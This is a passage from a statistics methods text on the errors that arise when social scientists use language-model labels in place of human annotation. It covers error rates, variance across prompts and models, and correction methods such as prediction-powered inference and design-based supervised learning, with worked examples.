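In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, using at least five prompts per task. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

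They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression with the human labels and repeated it with each set of model labels. They counted a model's result as wrong if the difference was significant with its labels but not with the human labels, significant with the human labels but not with its own, or significant with both but in opposite directions. Both regressions used the same texts, so a model that reproduced the human labels exactly would have had no wrong results.

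| Annotator | False difference found | True difference missed | Direction reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three other columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in almost a third of cases. Labels from the smallest models did so in half, which is hardly better than random labels. Even where GPT-4o's labels showed a true difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

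The risk ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. Baumann and colleagues found that the most important predictor of errors was whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, followed by the task, how close the result was to the significance threshold, and the model's F1 score. Error rates approached 70% near p = 0.05, where a few changed labels can move a result across the threshold, but errors were also common far from it. Together, the factors explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher cannot use them to identify the safe cases.

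A high F1 score offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Prompt wording made little difference on average, and agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk.

A dishonest researcher could distort results much more by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses without a true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, and the researcher could reverse 68% of the true differences. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

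They also tested 21 remedies, which combined different ways of choosing texts for people to label, using those labels and selecting the model. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected did not help much, and false differences still appeared in 30–38% of cases. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced this to about 10%. Two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning (explained below) and confidence-driven inference, also reduced false differences. Confidence-driven inference sends people more of the texts that the model has probably mislabelled. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more true differences than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

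That last comparison favours human labels somewhat, because the results were judged against the regression on all the human labels, and in some tasks a sample of 1,000 could make up as much as 70% of them. The study also tested only prompted models. A substitute fine-tuned on the study's own codebook might do better, but its errors can still differ between groups in ways that its F1 score will not show.

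### What an ordinary confidence interval leaves out

If 31% of 50,000 posts are against data centres, the ordinary 95% interval is ±0.4 percentage points. It covers only the chance involved in sampling the posts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the variation between prompts and between models. In simplified form, the variance of the result is

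σ²<sub>items</sub>/N + σ²<sub>prompts</sub>/V + σ²<sub>models</sub>/M,

for N items, V prompts and M models. More posts reduce only the first term. If reasonable prompts typically move the percentage by two points (one standard deviation), a study with one prompt should report about ±3.9 points, however many posts it has.

Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals for Chatbot Arena comparisons using one judge and one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around the result from one judge and one prompt. For safety ratings and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small. Using three judges with three prompts each would halve the standard error for the safety ratings, at nine times the cost.

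Reiter and colleagues found that the format of the task also affects the labels. They varied whether models labelled tweets singly or in groups of six, whether one request covered both offensive language and hate speech, and whether it asked for a confidence score. Repeating the same setup gave a median kappa of 0.91, but changing the format lowered it to 0.76. Labelling in groups of six reduced the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. Including the variation between formats and models widened the interval for that share from ±1.5 to ±12.8 points.

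Neither study's interval shows whether the labels are correct, because all the models may share an error. Correcting it takes gold labels.

### Combining many model labels with a few gold labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the model's labels for the whole collection and a random gold-labelled sample to estimate how far they are off. For a mean or a percentage, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator

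θ̂ = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub> − (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (f<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>),

where f is the model's label (1 for "in favour", 0 otherwise), y is the gold label, j runs over the N posts without gold labels and i over the n posts with them. The first term is the model's percentage and the second is its average error. The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²<sub>f−y</sub>/n + σ²<sub>f</sub>/N),

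where σ²<sub>f−y</sub> is the variance of the model's errors and σ²<sub>f</sub> that of its labels.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 50,000 posts, chosen at random, and find 100 in favour. The first annotator finds 80 of these and wrongly adds 45, so it counts 125, or 2.5 percentage points too many. It labels 12.5% of the other 49,000 posts "in favour", so the corrected estimate is 12.5% − 2.5% = 10%. The errors f − y are 1 for 45 posts, −1 for 20 and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.064, compared with 0.09 for the gold labels. The interval is therefore ±1.6 points, compared with ±1.9 for the 1,000 gold labels alone.

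If the model is poor, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from gold labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) solves this by multiplying the model's labels by a factor λ, which shrinks towards zero when those labels carry little information. The table compares the methods for the first annotator and for a much weaker one.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.90 |
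|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 12.5% ± 0.3 | 15.0% ± 0.3 |
| 1,000 gold labels alone | 10.0% ± 1.9 | 10.0% ± 1.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 10.0% ± 2.0 | 10.0% ± 4.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% ± 1.6 | 10.0% ± 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 10.0% ± 1.4 | 10.0% ± 1.7 |

The uncorrected results in the table have the narrowest intervals, but they are the only wrong ones. PPI++ is only modestly more precise than using gold labels alone. Even with unlimited model labels, its interval is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the gold-only interval, where ρ is the correlation between model and gold labels. For the first annotator, ρ is 0.68, so the interval is 0.73 times as wide.

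*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for regressions, applies the correction to each post. It replaces the label by

ỹ<sub>i</sub> = g<sub>i</sub> + (R<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub>)(y<sub>i</sub> − g<sub>i</sub>).

Here g<sub>i</sub> is a prediction of the gold label from the model's label and other information about the post, R<sub>i</sub> is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if not, and π<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the researcher selected the post for human labelling. If people label one post in 50 and g is simply the model's label, a human-labelled post that the model wrongly labelled as in favour gets the value 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49, which makes up for similar errors among the posts that nobody checked. The researcher then runs the regression on these values. Errors that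 differ between groups no longer bias the regression, because the gold sample contains them in the same proportions.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of each class in real datasets, using 100 gold labels per dataset to correct the estimates. On misinformation, the model was 78% accurate and its uncorrected share was off by nine points. The correction removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the gold labels alone. On empathy, the model was 40% accurate and its uncorrected share was off by 25 points. The correction removed this bias too, but its typical error was 4.7 points, the same as for the gold labels alone.

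The guarantee holds for large samples. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems et al., 2023), which supplied these datasets, reports that with only 25 gold labels, the intervals contained the true share more than 86% of the time rather than 95%. Small samples may also help explain why the corrections did worse than human labels alone in the tests by Baumann and colleagues, since estimating the correction adds noise.

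### What the correction needs from the gold labels

The correction is valid however accurate the model is, provided that the human gold labels come from a random sample of the posts under study or from a sample with known selection probabilities. Researchers may oversample posts that the substitute labels "in favour", as long as the calculation accounts for it. Dropping posts on which the human annotators disagreed, as several studies in earlier sections did, violates the sampling condition.

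The gold labels used to correct for the substitute's errors must not be the ones it was fine-tuned on. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call such reuse double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A substitute that has partly memorised its training posts makes few errors on them, so the correction comes out too small. If gold labels are scarce, the researcher can use cross-fitting, which means dividing them into, say, five parts, fine-tuning five models on four parts each, and measuring each model's errors on the part it was not trained on. In the experiments for *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), this gave narrower intervals than using half of the labels for training and half for correction.

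A new year of posts needs a new sample. Suppose true support rises from 10% to 30% while the first annotator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Its labels now give 27.5%, and subtracting last year's error of 2.5 points gives 25%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity would still give the correct 30%, an advantage Lee and colleagues emphasise. But those two rates can also change as the posts change.

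If the sociologist draws a fresh sample each year, replacing GPT-4 with a substitute won't create a false trend, even if the substitute is less accurate. However, a less accurate substitute gives a wider interval unless the sociologist labels more posts. In the table, the sociologist would need about 1,500 gold labels with the weaker annotator to get the same precision as 1,000 with the better one. This method works for percentages and regressions but does not correct individual labels. If the sociologist used the weaker annotator to find supporters of data centres to interview, six in ten of the posts it selected would not be in favour.
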